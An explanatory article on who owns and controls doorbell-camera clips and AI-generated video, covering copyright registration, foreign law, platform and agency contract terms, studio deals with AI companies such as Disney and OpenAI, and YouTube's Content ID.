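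She could also register the script and the drawing on their own before generating any video. The Office calls this the cleanest kind of claim because there is no AI-generated material to disclose. Its example is an author who writes a book in Spanish and has an AI translate it into English. Anyone who copies the translation also infringes the Spanish original. Likewise, a stranger who copies a shot of the keeper copies the registered drawing.

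Many claimants now go through this process. By June 2023, the Office had received fewer than 100 applications for works known to contain generated material. By January 2025, it had registered hundreds of such works, and a year later it told the Colorado court that it had registered thousands.

Movistar Plus+ quotes a warning that sorting human from generated material could be an extreme burden for film and television. That seems wrong about the form, which asks for a sentence or two. The warning fits a lawsuit better, because the other side can ask who or what made the particular frames it copied. A director could answer from her drawings, project files and rejected clips, but might struggle if she had kept only the finished film.

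An applicant who doesn't disclose AI-generated material can later lose a lawsuit over the work. Under US law, a court can disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Copyright Office would have refused the application had it known the truth. The court must ask the Office whether it would have refused. In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant knowingly failed to exclude material someone else created.

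In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), however, the Supreme Court held that a claimant who made an honest mistake about the law had not knowingly given false information. That defence becomes less believable as more people learn of the Copyright Office's rule on AI.

The Copyright Office can also cancel a registration without a lawsuit. It had registered *Zarya of the Dawn* as an ordinary comic book, and started cancellation proceedings after Kashtanova announced the registration on social media. It then replaced the certificate with a narrower one. An applicant who loses a registration keeps whatever copyright she had and can apply again, but she generally can't claim statutory damages or legal fees for copying that began before the new registration.

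### Other countries

Chinese courts have ruled both for and against copyright in AI-generated work, so far mostly in cases about still pictures. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a portrait of a woman made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because the user's choice of prompts and settings showed intellectual effort. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) describes a later decision in favour of a claimant who had written more than 30 prompts and then edited the image in Photoshop. Allen also used Photoshop and wrote about twenty times as many prompts, but the US Copyright Office did not accept that he had made the picture.

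In 2025, another Chinese court, in Zhangjiagang, rejected a copyright claim over AI-generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped children's chair because the claimant could not reproduce the images or supply records of how she had made them. Chinese courts seem willing to treat prompting as authorship, but they want evidence of the process.

Thaler also applied in India to register the picture he had tried to register in the United States, and lost for nearly the opposite reason. Under Indian law, when a computer generates a text, a play, a piece of music or an artwork, the author is whoever "causes the work to be created". In August 2026 the Registrar of Copyrights decided that the picture was original and that Thaler had caused its creation, because he designed the system and chose its training and inputs. But the Registrar rejected the application because Thaler would not agree unconditionally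 to replace the machine's name with his own, Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*.

Thaler appealed, and the Delhi High Court has listed the case for March 2027, according to Thyagarajan's *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*. The Registrar's reasoning could help people who prompt a model, although Thaler had built the one he used. That reasoning doesn't directly cover video, because India has a separate rule that makes a film's producer its author.

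Britain has a similar provision in section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for creating a computer-generated work as its author. It is unclear who that is when a customer uses a company's AI model. In 2006 a judge decided that the programmer of a pool video game, not the player, was the author of its images. That might favour the AI company, though a prompt shapes a picture more than a player's shot does.

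The British government may repeal the section. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, it leaned towards doing so unless someone could show that the section was useful. Repeal would matter less for video than for generated pictures and music, because the section does not cover films. The British copyright in films, which protects even uncreative doorbell footage, seems to cover generated video files too. In Britain, the lighthouse director could therefore own the copyright even in her shot of the waves, because she arranged for it to be made, though no British court appears to have tested this.

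In the European Union, copyright requires a work to be the author's own intellectual creation, and a claimant may have to prove that it is. Arushi (2026) reports in *Can AI-generated 'Brainrot' characters qualify as copyright-protected works?* that the Court of Genoa dismissed a claim over viral "Brainrot" characters because the claimants had not proved that they were the authors or that the characters reflected their creative contribution.

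A claimant who cannot establish copyright might still claim the related right in film recordings. It is unclear whether anyone records anything when a model generates a clip. The EU's definition of a film seems wide enough to cover such clips, and computer animation is also made without filming anything. But the right exists to reward the producer's investment, and a person who typed a two-line prompt has invested very little. EU law sets no minimum investment for this right, however, and the EU's highest court does not appear to have ruled on generated video.

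## How do contracts divide control of footage that may have no owner?

Most companies that handle doorbell clips or generated video license them rather than claim to own them. The supplier promises that it holds the rights, gives the company a broad licence, and often agrees to cover the company's losses if that promise is false. The company can then use the footage whether or not a court would find any copyright in it.

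### Doorbell companies

The terms of service of Ring (2025), Amazon's doorbell company, let it store, process and use any clip to run its service. If a customer shares a clip through Ring's app, its Neighbors network or a share link, Ring also gets an "unlimited, nonexclusive, royalty-free, perpetual, irrevocable, and fully sublicensable" right to use it anywhere, for any purpose. A householder who sends a newsroom a share link has therefore allowed Ring to license the same clip to a rival newsroom. Downloading the file and emailing it would probably avoid this, because the clause covers only sharing through Ring.

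Ring customers who share a clip warrant that they "own or otherwise control all of the rights" in it. If the clip has no copyright, that warranty may be true but worthless, because there are no rights to control. Ring doesn't need to know whether the clip has copyright, because the customer also agrees to indemnify it against claims related to the clip. Those claims seem more likely to come from a person shown in the clip than from a rival copyright owner.

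LoMonte and Reed point out that two parties cannot make a work eligible for copyright by agreeing that it is. They read the doorbell companies' ownership clauses as a precaution in case some rights turn out to exist. By their account, Ring's 2024 terms recognised that users owned the content they shared. The 2025 terms omit this and describe all content "made available through" Ring's products as the property of Ring or "its content suppliers". This probably changes little. A householder can presumably call herself a supplier, and she keeps any copyright that exists because Ring takes only a licence.

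Google's *Nest Additional Terms of Service* (2025) contain no copyright clause for camera footage and treat it as personal data. The customer is the "data controller", who decides what happens to the data, and Google processes it on the customer's behalf. Where European data protection law applies, Google promises to follow the customer's instructions and to return or delete the footage on request. A household can rely on these promises without proving that anyone authored the footage.

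But Google also states that, where that law applies, Nest cameras are for "purely personal and household use". Selling a clip to a television channel does not seem to be household use. Ring likewise allows ordinary customers only personal and non-commercial use of its products, though it is unclear whether selling a recording counts as commercial use of the doorbell.

### Agencies

A viral-video agency looks for popular clips online, signs up the people who posted them, and sells licences to broadcasters and websites. It handles too many clips to research the law on each one, so it needs a quick rule about ownership. Newsflare's *What do Copyright and Licensing mean?* gives the rule as "Did you shoot it? You own it." *Can I send you pictures or videos taken by other photographers?*, from the British news agency SWNS, similarly states that the copyright holder is almost always the person who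 took the picture or video. Neither rule identifies the owner of a doorbell clip, because nobody shot it.

ViralPress' *Frequently Asked Questions* treat security camera video as belonging to the person who bought the system and was operating it. With phones, the person holding the phone owns the video, even if the phone belongs to someone else. The agency therefore gives weight to the purchase when nobody is filming. American law offers little support for relying on the purchase, because owning a camera does not make anyone an author. The approach fits British law better, because the buyer of a security system has usually made the arrangements for the filming.

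SWNS's contributor agreement licenses "all the rights you hold" in the footage, which works even if the contributor holds none. But the contributor also warrants that she holds the copyright, and that can be false. If a doorbell owner in Ohio signs, her warranty is probably true for Britain but false for the United States. If a warranty is false, SWNS may withhold her share of the revenue, which is normally half of each individual sale. She therefore bears the risk of a legal question that no court has answered.

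She also warrants, to the best of her knowledge, that everyone identifiable in the clip has consented. A doorbell camera records couriers and passers-by who have not consented, so she is more likely to break this promise than the one about copyright.

LADbible, a British publisher of viral clips, asks for more in *Single Video or Multi*, its 2024 terms for contributors. The supplier receives a credit and licenses the clip in perpetuity "with full title guarantee". She must produce evidence of ownership within five business days if LADbible asks for it, and must cover LADbible's losses if she breaks any promise. LADbible limits its own liability to £50 in most cases. An English court might not enforce the harshest terms against a private individual, because unfair terms do not bind consumers. LADbible also treats an incorrect copyright complaint against it on a site such as Facebook as a serious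 breach. The ability to complain to a platform evidently has value apart from any right to sue.

Agencies prefer exclusive deals, and ViralPress and ViralHog both explain that competing sellers would drive the price down. Exclusivity also matters in American courts, where only the copyright owner or an exclusive licensee can sue for infringement. A contributor who signs with ViralHog agrees that nobody else can distribute the video, but if she has already shared it through a Ring link, Ring has a permanent right to distribute it.

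*Amateur Footage*, a study by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, describes agencies that go beyond a licence and buy the copyright outright, and others that share revenue with the uploader. If the footage has no copyright, an agency that paid a householder up front for it may have bought nothing. An agency that shares revenue risks much less, because it pays only if the clip earns something.

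### The video from the pig pen

Jukin Media offered licences for the skydiving video even though the landowner who supplied it had only found the camera in a pig pen. A reader of Techdirt's article on the video pointed out that somebody is clearly filming for several seconds before the camera falls. That person may own the copyright in those seconds. Nobody controlled the camera after that, so in the United States the rest of the video may have no copyright. The landowner was not the author of either part, and British law would not have changed this, because the landowner had not arranged the filming.

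Jukin Media tells buyers that it validates the copyright, secures the rights and clears the content for use. According to *Jukin's Ongoing Partnership Program*, if someone else filmed a regular contributor's video, the company arranges for that person to assign the copyright to the contributor. For this video, that would have meant finding whoever dropped the camera. The YouTube description gave no sign that anyone had done so, though Jukin might have done it privately.

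If nobody obtained rights from the person who had been filming, a broadcaster that paid Jukin got a promise that Jukin would not sue, but that person could still sue the broadcaster over the opening seconds. The broadcaster could then claim against Jukin under any warranty it had negotiated, and Jukin could claim against the landowner. Neither the broadcaster, Jukin nor the landowner could win a copyright case against a website that used the video without paying, because the person filming was the only one likely to hold any rights.

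Techdirt argued that if Jukin was offering a copyright licence, the offer was "copyfraud", a false claim to copyright. US law makes it a crime to put a false copyright notice on a work with fraudulent intent, but only a prosecutor can bring the case. An email address for licensing enquiries is also not a copyright notice.

Sellers can also argue that charging for unowned material is lawful. The photographer Carol Highsmith, who had given thousands of her pictures to the public through the Library of Congress, sued Getty Images and others in 2016 after her foundation received a demand to pay for using one of them. A reader of the Techdirt article quoted Getty's reply that anyone may sell copies of public-domain works and set conditions on their use. The judge dismissed her copyright claims, and the parties settled the rest. Getty's argument is sound for a customer who gets the file from the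 agency and accepts its conditions, but it does not justify charging someone who got the picture elsewhere, as Highsmith's foundation had.

### AI services

OpenAI gives its users "all our right, title, and interest, if any" in what its models produce, according to the *Provision record* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The words "if any" mean that OpenAI does not promise it has any rights to transfer. In the United States, it probably has none when a clip comes from a text prompt alone.

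The clause still helps the user, because OpenAI cannot easily claim the clip later. That could matter in Britain, where it is unsettled whether the company or the customer counts as making the arrangements for a generated film. ConductAtlas also quotes the design service Canva, which tells users that they own their content "as between you and Canva". That wording settles ownership only between Canva and the user, and leaves open whether the user has rights against anyone else.

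Unlike services that give users any rights in the output, the music service Udio now keeps those rights for itself and its licensors, according to Luminate.

OpenAI also warns that different users may receive similar output, and that its assignment to one user does not cover what another receives. OpenAI could therefore assign nearly identical clips to two advertisers. If a copyright existed, the advertisers might have to dispute who owns it, but without one, neither can stop the other from using its clip.

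Services also attach conditions. OpenAI forbids customers to use its output to develop competing models. As of 2025, Midjourney gave users ownership of what they made only as far as the law allowed, required companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue to buy a more expensive plan, and took a permanent licence to users' prompts and images. These conditions bind only the customer, so a competitor that finds a customer's generated clip on a public website and trains a model on it has not broken the agreement.

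Householders who submit doorbell-camera clips usually promise to indemnify the company that receives them. AI providers often indemnify their customers instead. Google, Adobe and OpenAI have offered some paying business customers cover against claims that an output infringes someone else's copyright, but this does not compensate a customer who discovers that the output has no copyright.

Some buyers treat the lack of an owner as a defect. *Legal requirements for video template submissions* generally bars public-domain images from templates submitted to Adobe's stock library, because Adobe requires full ownership of all rights, not just permission to use them. Yet the library has accepted AI-generated images since 2022, and many of those may have no owner in the United States.

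### Following one clip from the doorstep to a stranger

Suppose a Ring doorbell in Ohio records a delivery van rolling down a driveway into a pond. The resident downloads the clip and signs SWNS's contributor agreement. SWNS licenses the clip to a broadcaster in London, which shows it in a news bulletin. A stranger then copies it from the bulletin and posts it online.

In the United States, the raw clip probably has no copyright, so nobody could bring a successful copyright claim at any step. In Britain, the householder probably owns a film copyright in it. The table shows the possible claims.

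| Between | Claims in contract | Claims in copyright, if the clip is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Householder and Ring | Either, mostly through arbitration | Householder, if Ring uses the clip beyond its permission |
| Householder and SWNS | Householder for her share of sales; SWNS for a false warranty | Householder, if SWNS goes on selling after the agreement ends |
| SWNS and broadcaster | SWNS for fees and forbidden uses; broadcaster if SWNS had no right to license | SWNS, in limited cases |
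| Householder and broadcaster | None | Householder, if the broadcaster exceeds its licence |
| Any of them and the stranger | None | Householder; SWNS, in limited cases; broadcaster, for copying its broadcast |

If a householder downloads a Ring clip and does not share it through Ring, the company may use it only to run its service. If Ring gave the clip to a television show anyway, she could claim breach of contract, and perhaps breach of privacy law. She would normally have to go to arbitration or a small claims court, and Ring limits its liability to what she paid for the product or service in the previous twelve months. Ring's terms let either side ask an ordinary court to stop infringement of a copyright or other intellectual property right, but she would struggle to use that exception if her clip has no copyright.

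**Householder and SWNS.** If SWNS sells the clip and keeps all the money, the householder can sue for her share without proving that she owns a copyright, although SWNS could argue that her warranty was false. Her claim would be weaker if SWNS had sold the clip as part of a large package, because SWNS decides what each item in such a package is worth and pays nothing for the least valuable ones.

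In its *Standard Terms and Conditions*, the news agency SWNS warrants that it has the right to grant the licence, but makes the buyer solely responsible for checking that it is free to use the footage. If SWNS had no right to license a clip, a broadcaster that bought it could rely on the warranty, but could recover no more than the fees for the contract period, even if it lost far more in a lawsuit.

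SWNS can sue if the broadcaster doesn't pay, resells the clip or puts it on YouTube without consent. The broadcaster has also agreed not to buy a licence directly from the householder. This promise helps SWNS most where no copyright exists, because its position then depends entirely on being the supplier of the file.

Under SWNS's terms, the licence stops as soon as the contract ends. A broadcaster that kept showing an ordinary film after that would infringe its copyright. If the clip has no copyright, SWNS would have to rely on a promise that outlasts the contract, but the clauses it lists as surviving cover liability and confidentiality, not permitted use. A broadcaster might therefore be free to keep an unprotected clip in its programmes forever. A British broadcaster could not count on this, because the clip is probably protected in Britain.

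The householder and the broadcaster have no contract with each other. English law sometimes lets an outsider enforce a contract made for her benefit, but SWNS excludes this right in its agreements with contributors and buyers. If the broadcaster uses the clip beyond what its licence allows, the householder can sue only for copyright infringement, and only if she owns copyright in the clip.

She could have dealt with a broadcaster directly, though not necessarily on better terms. Under ABC News' *License Agreement*, an undated form for people who submit footage, the contributor receives no payment, warrants that the events were not staged, and agrees to cover the network's costs from any authorised use of the footage. If the van's driver sued ABC for invading his privacy, the network could ask the contributor to pay its legal costs. The form also provides for crediting a copyright owner other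 than the contributor, so ABC does not assume that the contributor made the video.

A person who copies a clip from a news bulletin has not signed a contract. SWNS states that anyone who uses its content without a licence agrees to pay £500 for each item. That might bind someone who took the clip from SWNS's website after accepting its terms, but it probably could not bind someone who recorded a television programme, because people cannot agree to terms they have had no chance to see.

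In Britain the householder could sue the stranger for infringing her film copyright. A non-exclusive licensee such as SWNS can usually sue only if the copying is directly connected to something it was licensed to do and the owner signed a licence that expressly lets it sue. This probably explains why contributors give SWNS the right to sue infringers. The broadcaster could sue as well, because British law protects the broadcast itself.

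In the United States the stranger can probably post the raw clip without breaking copyright law, but not the newsreader's narration. Some American courts also recognise a claim for taking "hot news", but the federal appeals court in New York has limited it to direct competitors who take time-sensitive information that someone else paid to gather. The claim might help against a rival news service on the first day, but not against an individual posting on social media.

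### When American copyright law overrides a contract

American courts disagree about how far a contract can restrict copying, even by someone who agreed to it. Contracts come under state law. Section 301 of the federal Copyright Act displaces a state-law claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights.

Footage with no author still meets the first condition. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, the telephone listings case, Judge Easterbrook explained that material can be of a type that copyright covers even if the particular item has no copyright. Otherwise, a state could grant exclusive rights over the things Congress had left free. Video is such a type, so a dispute over a doorbell clip depends on whether a promise not to copy it is equivalent to copyright.

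Easterbrook thought a contract right was not equivalent to copyright, because a promise affects only the people who make it. The federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in 2022 in *ML Genius v. Google*. Genius, a website where people transcribe song lyrics, did not own the lyrics, but its terms forbade visitors to copy its transcriptions for commercial use. To catch violators, it alternated straight and curly apostrophes in a pattern that spelled "red handed" in Morse code. The pattern appeared in lyrics in Google's search results, and Genius sued Google and its supplier, LyricFind, for breach of contract.

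The court held that federal law displaced Genius's contract claim. It refused to exempt all contracts from section 301 and looked at what the promise required. Genius wanted to stop people reproducing lyrics without permission, a right copyright owners already have. Because the decision was a summary order, it does not bind later judges of the same court. The Supreme Court declined to review it in 2023.

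*ML Genius* weakens the contract claims of an agency with a doubtful title. Suppose the operator of a New York website clicks to accept an agency's terms, which forbid reposting an unprotected doorbell clip, and reposts it anyway. A court that followed *ML Genius* might dismiss the agency's contract claim because the promise gives the agency no more protection than copyright would, while one that followed *ProCD* would probably enforce the promise.

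An agency has a safer claim when it sues for an agreed price. In *Forest Park Pictures v. Universal* (2012), the federal appeals court in New York allowed a claim by a company that had pitched an idea for a television series and alleged that the network had agreed to pay for the idea if it used it. The court distinguished this from a copyright claim because copyright lets an owner forbid copying but doesn't include a promise of payment. An agency in New York would therefore do better to charge its customers for each use than to rely only on their promise not to copy.

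In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued an Israeli company that collects public information from websites and sells it. X claimed, among other things, that Bright Data had broken terms forbidding automated copying. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the case. X's users keep the copyright in their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, yet X was trying to decide who could copy the posts and on what terms. Alsup reasoned that this would let X run a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted, including by restricting material that Congress had left free for anyone to use.

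Alsup reached this result without the section 301 test, by applying the broader principle that a federal statute overrides state law that obstructs the statute's purpose. He later allowed X to pursue claims that the scraping had overloaded its servers, because those claims did not depend on a right to control copying.

Like X, Ring has a non-exclusive licence to the clips that customers share on Neighbors. If Ring sued another company for breaching its terms by collecting those clips in bulk, that company could use Alsup's reasoning. The argument would be much weaker against a householder who sold a single clip under an individual agreement, because she is not setting the rules for millions of other people's videos. However, other courts do not have to follow Alsup, and the reasoning in *ProCD* favours companies that make every customer accept the same terms.

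### When the lack of protection leaves more room for a contract

European law can produce the opposite result. The Dutch company PR Aviation compared the prices of cheap flights on its website and charged a commission on bookings. It took data from Ryanair's website, where visitors had to tick a box accepting terms that forbade automated extraction for commercial purposes. Ryanair sued for infringement of its rights in the data and for breach of contract.

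The EU's Database Directive protects some databases by copyright and others by a special right for makers who have invested substantially in them. It also gives lawful users of a protected database certain freedoms, such as extracting small parts of it, and voids any contract term that removes those freedoms. A Dutch appeals court found that Ryanair had not shown the necessary investment, but PR Aviation argued that it was still entitled to those freedoms.

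In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court held that the Database Directive's limits on contracts do not apply to a database that neither copyright nor the database right protects. The directive therefore did not stop Ryanair from restricting use of its data by contract, subject to national law. Without a database right, Ryanair could impose stricter terms than it could have with one.

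The ruling concerned databases, so it applies to video only by analogy. British law has a similar pattern for films. A contract cannot take away the right to quote fairly from a work protected by copyright, but that rule does not apply to a work without copyright. A British householder who licenses a doorbell clip therefore cannot use the contract to prevent fair quotation if copyright protects the clip.

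The analogy matters more for generated video in the European Union, where it is uncertain whether a clip made from a short prompt qualifies for copyright or for the related right in films. If it qualifies for neither, the company that supplies it might be able to use its terms to forbid customers from quoting, parodying or analysing the clip, as Ryanair forbade extraction, provided that national contract and consumer law allowed this. The company could enforce those terms against a customer who had accepted them, but not against a viewer who copied the clip from the customer's website.

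## What have rights holders and AI companies agreed about generated video?

Disney owns the copyright in Stitch, the alien from *Lilo & Stitch*, even though an AI-generated clip of him may have no copyright owner in the United States. Film studios and record labels have used such rights to bargain with AI companies over what people can generate and what they may do with the results.

### Disney and OpenAI

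On 11 December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year agreement to let people put Disney characters into videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator and social app. Users would type a prompt and get a short clip to share. OpenAI (2025) said the deal covered over 200 "animated, masked and creature characters", including some from Disney's Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars brands, along with their costumes, props, vehicles and settings. ChatGPT's image generator would draw on the same characters, and the streaming service Disney+ would show a selection of the Sora clips.

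The agreement left out performers' likenesses and voices. This probably explains its odd description of the characters, since cartoons, masked figures and creatures can appear without an actor's face. Han Solo was included only in animated or illustrated versions, so Sora would have had to generate a cartoon Han Solo but block one that looked like Harrison Ford.

Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, become a major customer, and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares at a set price. OpenAI was to pay for the use of Disney's characters entirely in warrants rather than cash, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). What Disney earned from the licence therefore depended on OpenAI becoming more valuable.

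When Disney and OpenAI announced the deal, both said they still had to negotiate definitive agreements and get board approval. Disney warned investors that the agreements might never be signed. OpenAI expected the characters to reach Sora in early 2026.

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said it was closing Sora, six months after launching the app. Its farewell to users promised details on "preserving your work" (Finn, 2026, *OpenAI Shutting Down Sora Video Platform*). Bloomberg reported that OpenAI wanted to simplify its product range and was winding down its partnership with Disney. Disney said it respected OpenAI's decision "to exit the video generation business" and would keep working with AI platforms, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026).

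The partnership lasted less than four months. Luminate writes that it "would have allowed" users to make Disney videos, which suggests that Sora never offered the licensed characters to the public.

### Who would have owned the clips?

Neither company said in its announcement who would own the clips. They promised controls to respect content owners' rights in the models' output, but that could mean many things. OpenAI's ordinary terms gave users whatever rights OpenAI had in the output, and Luminate found that those terms did not mention Disney.

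This gap would hardly have mattered to Disney for a clip made from a prompt alone. If a fan had asked Sora for a video of Stitch riding a wave, OpenAI would probably have had no copyright to pass on, and the fan couldn't have sold the video without Disney's permission because Stitch was in it.

A fan who wrote dialogue for Stitch, recorded it herself and edited six clips into a sketch could have caused Disney more trouble. Without permission to use Stitch, though, she would probably own very little of the sketch, because US law denies copyright to any part of a work that uses someone else's protected material unlawfully. In *Anderson v. Stallone* (1989), a federal court in California held that a writer had no copyright in his outline for a fourth *Rocky* film because he had used the *Rocky* characters without permission.

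A licence removes that obstacle. A fan working with Disney's permission could own her jokes and her editing, and Disney+ would then need her permission to stream them. Studios therefore have a good reason to want the AI service's terms to specify who owns the output. Several intellectual property lawyers told Luminate that ownership was probably central to negotiating such deals.

### Udio, Suno and the record labels

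Udio and Suno generate songs from prompts. The major record labels sued both in 2024 for copying recordings to train their models. In late 2025 Universal and Warner settled with Udio, and Warner settled with Suno. The settlements came with licensing deals that are meant to let users remix songs whose rights holders have opted in. Luminate reported in March 2026 that the remix features had not yet arrived.

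Under Udio's revised terms, "the Company and/or its licensors own all right, title and interest" in what users generate. Users may still make the music and listen to it. Suno's terms did not yet mention Warner when Luminate checked them.

Udio's clause matters most when users add something of their own, such as lyrics, because they may have signed away their rights in the result. The clause also stops them from validly licensing those rights to anyone else. The words "and/or" leave open whether Udio or a label is the owner, which matters little to users but would matter to the labels if Udio were sold or went bankrupt.

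Labels may need such a clause more than Disney does, since a clip of Stitch nearly always shows something that Disney owns. US copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds, so even a close imitation does not infringe it. A generated remix that imitates a singer without reusing the recording may therefore contain nothing that the label owns. The melody and lyrics may still be under copyright, but a music publisher often owns those rights. Luminate also says that ownership is murkier for a remix with no identifiable part of the original than for a clip of a well-defined character.

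### How to control a clip that nobody owns

An AI company can refuse to generate a clip. OpenAI first planned to let Sora generate copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out. After complaints from Hollywood, it switched to asking owners to opt in, according to Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025). After that change, a studio's characters should have stayed out of Sora if the studio did nothing.

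A service can apply such a rule at several stages. It can check the prompt for names such as "Stitch", check any picture the user uploads, and check the finished frames before showing them. Checking the prompt takes little computing, but a user can get around it by asking for a small blue alien with enormous ears. Checking the frames catches more of these attempts, but the company must decide how much resemblance to allow.

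These filters do not have to match copyright law. The Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie* (1928) has been in the public domain in the United States since 2024, but a studio and an AI company could still agree to block every version of Mickey. A filter might also block a parody that a court would allow as fair use. The user usually cannot appeal to a judge and may not learn why the request failed.

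The second method is to limit what users do with a finished clip. The service's terms might forbid them to sell it or use it in an advertisement. Some services also enforce such limits technically. When Udio settled with Universal in October 2025, it stopped users from downloading the songs they made, which left little chance of selling them. After complaints, it gave users 48 hours to save the songs they had already made.

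The studio also keeps its copyright in the character. If a stranger copies the surfing clip from Disney+, Disney can sue for copying Stitch, even though nobody owns the rest of the clip. If the stranger crops Stitch out and keeps the wave, Disney probably has no copyright claim.

| Method of control | Someone using the licensed service | A stranger who copies the clip | Someone using another company's model |
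|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Stops the clip before it exists | No effect | No effect |
| Terms of use | Apply if the company notices a breach and acts | Usually no effect | No effect |
| Copyright in the character | Applies if the user goes beyond the permission | Applies to the character only | Applies to the character only |

### The studios and ByteDance

The AI-generated video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt in February 2026 led to a different kind of agreement. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent ByteDance a letter demanding that it stop infringing its members' rights. Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported that the letter alleged "pervasive and widespread infringement" and was the association's first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company.

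The MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding on 17 August. It covers ByteDance's video model, Seedance, and its image model, Seedream, as offered through TikTok, TikTok's US joint venture, the video editor CapCut and the AI app Dreamina. The two sides did not share the specific details (Knapp, *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, 2026). ByteDance had reportedly already built protections into Seedance 2.5 and its newest version of Seedream (PetaPixel, *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights*, 2026).

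ByteDance's agreement with the MPA does not seem to be a licence, unlike Disney's deal with OpenAI. The companies announced safeguards but did not mention ByteDance paying the studios or users gaining permission to make videos of the studios' characters. ByteDance got an end to the dispute, at least officially, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA*. A memorandum of understanding often records what the parties intend without creating duties that a court would enforce, and it is unclear whether this one is enforceable. The studios can at least test the filters by asking Seedance for videos of their characters.

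The safeguards might not even stop the clip that started the argument. The announcement was about intellectual property in film and television, but Cruise and Pitt were not playing characters from any particular film, and studios do not own actors' faces. The people a face filter would protect have had to press for one separately. According to NPR, OpenAI restricted Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and Mister Rogers, the children's television presenter, only after protests from family estates and an actors' union.

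Disney made a deal with TikTok less than two weeks before the ByteDance announcement. CBS News' *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars* reports that users will be able to make short videos drawing on Disney's films and shows. Some of these videos will appear on Disney+, according to *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+* (Lang, 2026). Disney had wanted much the same from Sora, but TikTok was a social network that already had an audience.

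### What Google has offered

Google has also approached the studios. On the day Disney announced its OpenAI deal, Axios reported that Disney had sent Google a letter accusing it of copyright infringement. By the summer of 2026, Google was offering to pay. MediaPost's *Google's AI Needs* says Google had held many introductory meetings with Hollywood studios, and cites a *Los Angeles Times* report that Google could pay a studio such as Disney about $40 million for the right to generate content from a single character.

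At that price, the 200 characters in the Sora deal would have cost $8 billion. Few of them are probably worth as much as the most famous ones, so the real figure would be lower. Still, the gap between that sum and a payment in OpenAI warrants shows that characters have no settled price. No agreement on these terms appears to have been signed by early December.

Reports of the talks describe separate permissions for Google to copy films and programmes to train its models and for its users to generate the characters. A studio could sell only the first, in which case Google would need filters to keep the characters out of its output.

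gen-ai.news' *Google needs Hollywood more than the studios need AI* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge, warns that selling training rights could weaken the studios' legal position later. In American courts it could also strengthen it. Judges deciding whether copying is fair use consider whether it harms the market for licences, and actual sales are good evidence that such a market exists.

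In June 2026, Google invested about $75 million in A24, an independent film company, as part of a research partnership with its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, according to *Google invests $75 million in A24* (Constantin, 2026). The investment gives Google a close relationship with film-makers, but it does not by itself give the public permission to generate anything from A24's films.

### Do the contracts matter more than copyright?

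The lawyer Michael Jury thinks contracts usually matter more than copyright, and these deals fit his view in some respects. Disney and an AI company can agree in a few months what users may do with a clip, while a court might take years to decide who owns it. For a licensed clip made from a short prompt, the service's terms may be the only ownership rules people consult.

But the studios could get these contracts only because they already had copyrights to enforce. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it in September. The three also sued MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. A letter from Disney led Character.AI, a chatbot service, to change how it used Disney's characters. ByteDance negotiated after a similar letter. Jury himself accepts that copyright can affect a company's negotiating position. Someone who invents a character entirely by prompting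 may have no copyright to enforce against an AI company, and is unlikely to be offered a similar contract.

The terms are hard to enforce against users. An AI company can close the account of a user who sells a clip, but it first has to notice the sale, which may happen on another website. Suing a fan would usually cost far more than it recovered, and some fans would be children, who can generally back out of contracts in the United States. A court might also hold that federal copyright law overrides a mere promise not to copy.

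A studio may not be able to sue under an AI company's terms, because the user's contract is with the AI company. Udio's terms mention "its licensors," which gives the labels some basis for arguing that the clause exists for their benefit. Disney would have had a weaker argument under OpenAI's terms, which did not mention Disney, and might have had to press OpenAI to act instead. The lawyers Luminate interviewed expected AI companies to add rights holders to their terms as the new features launched.

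Filters avoid many of these problems because they don't depend on users keeping promises, but they work only inside a service whose owner is willing to run them. If Sora blocks a character, a user can try a model whose maker has no agreement with the studio, and the studio must again rely on copyright.

Another weakness of these agreements is that a licence can end when the AI company closes its product. OpenAI closed Sora for business reasons apparently unrelated to Disney's rights, and the licence ended with it. If the Disney feature had already launched, fans might have been left with thousands of clips made under an expired licence. Their right to keep posting them would have depended on a contract between Disney and OpenAI that they had never seen. Disney would still have owned the characters, but a label that relied on Udio's ownership clause would be worse off if Udio closed, because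 that clause might be its only claim to many of the tracks.

Disney's latest deal should leave it less exposed to the behaviour of the public. In November 2026 it agreed with Adobe to develop generative models tailored to its properties (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). The companies describe the models as "artist-led", which suggests that they are mainly for people working on Disney productions. Disney usually knows who those people are and can write rules into their contracts, although it still depends on Adobe to keep providing the technology.

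## How does Content ID decide who controls a clip?

Content ID gives control of a clip to whichever company supplied YouTube with a matching file. The company keeps control unless an uploader objects, and it is the first to judge the objection. Content ID applies to uploaders even if they never agreed to a licence with the company.

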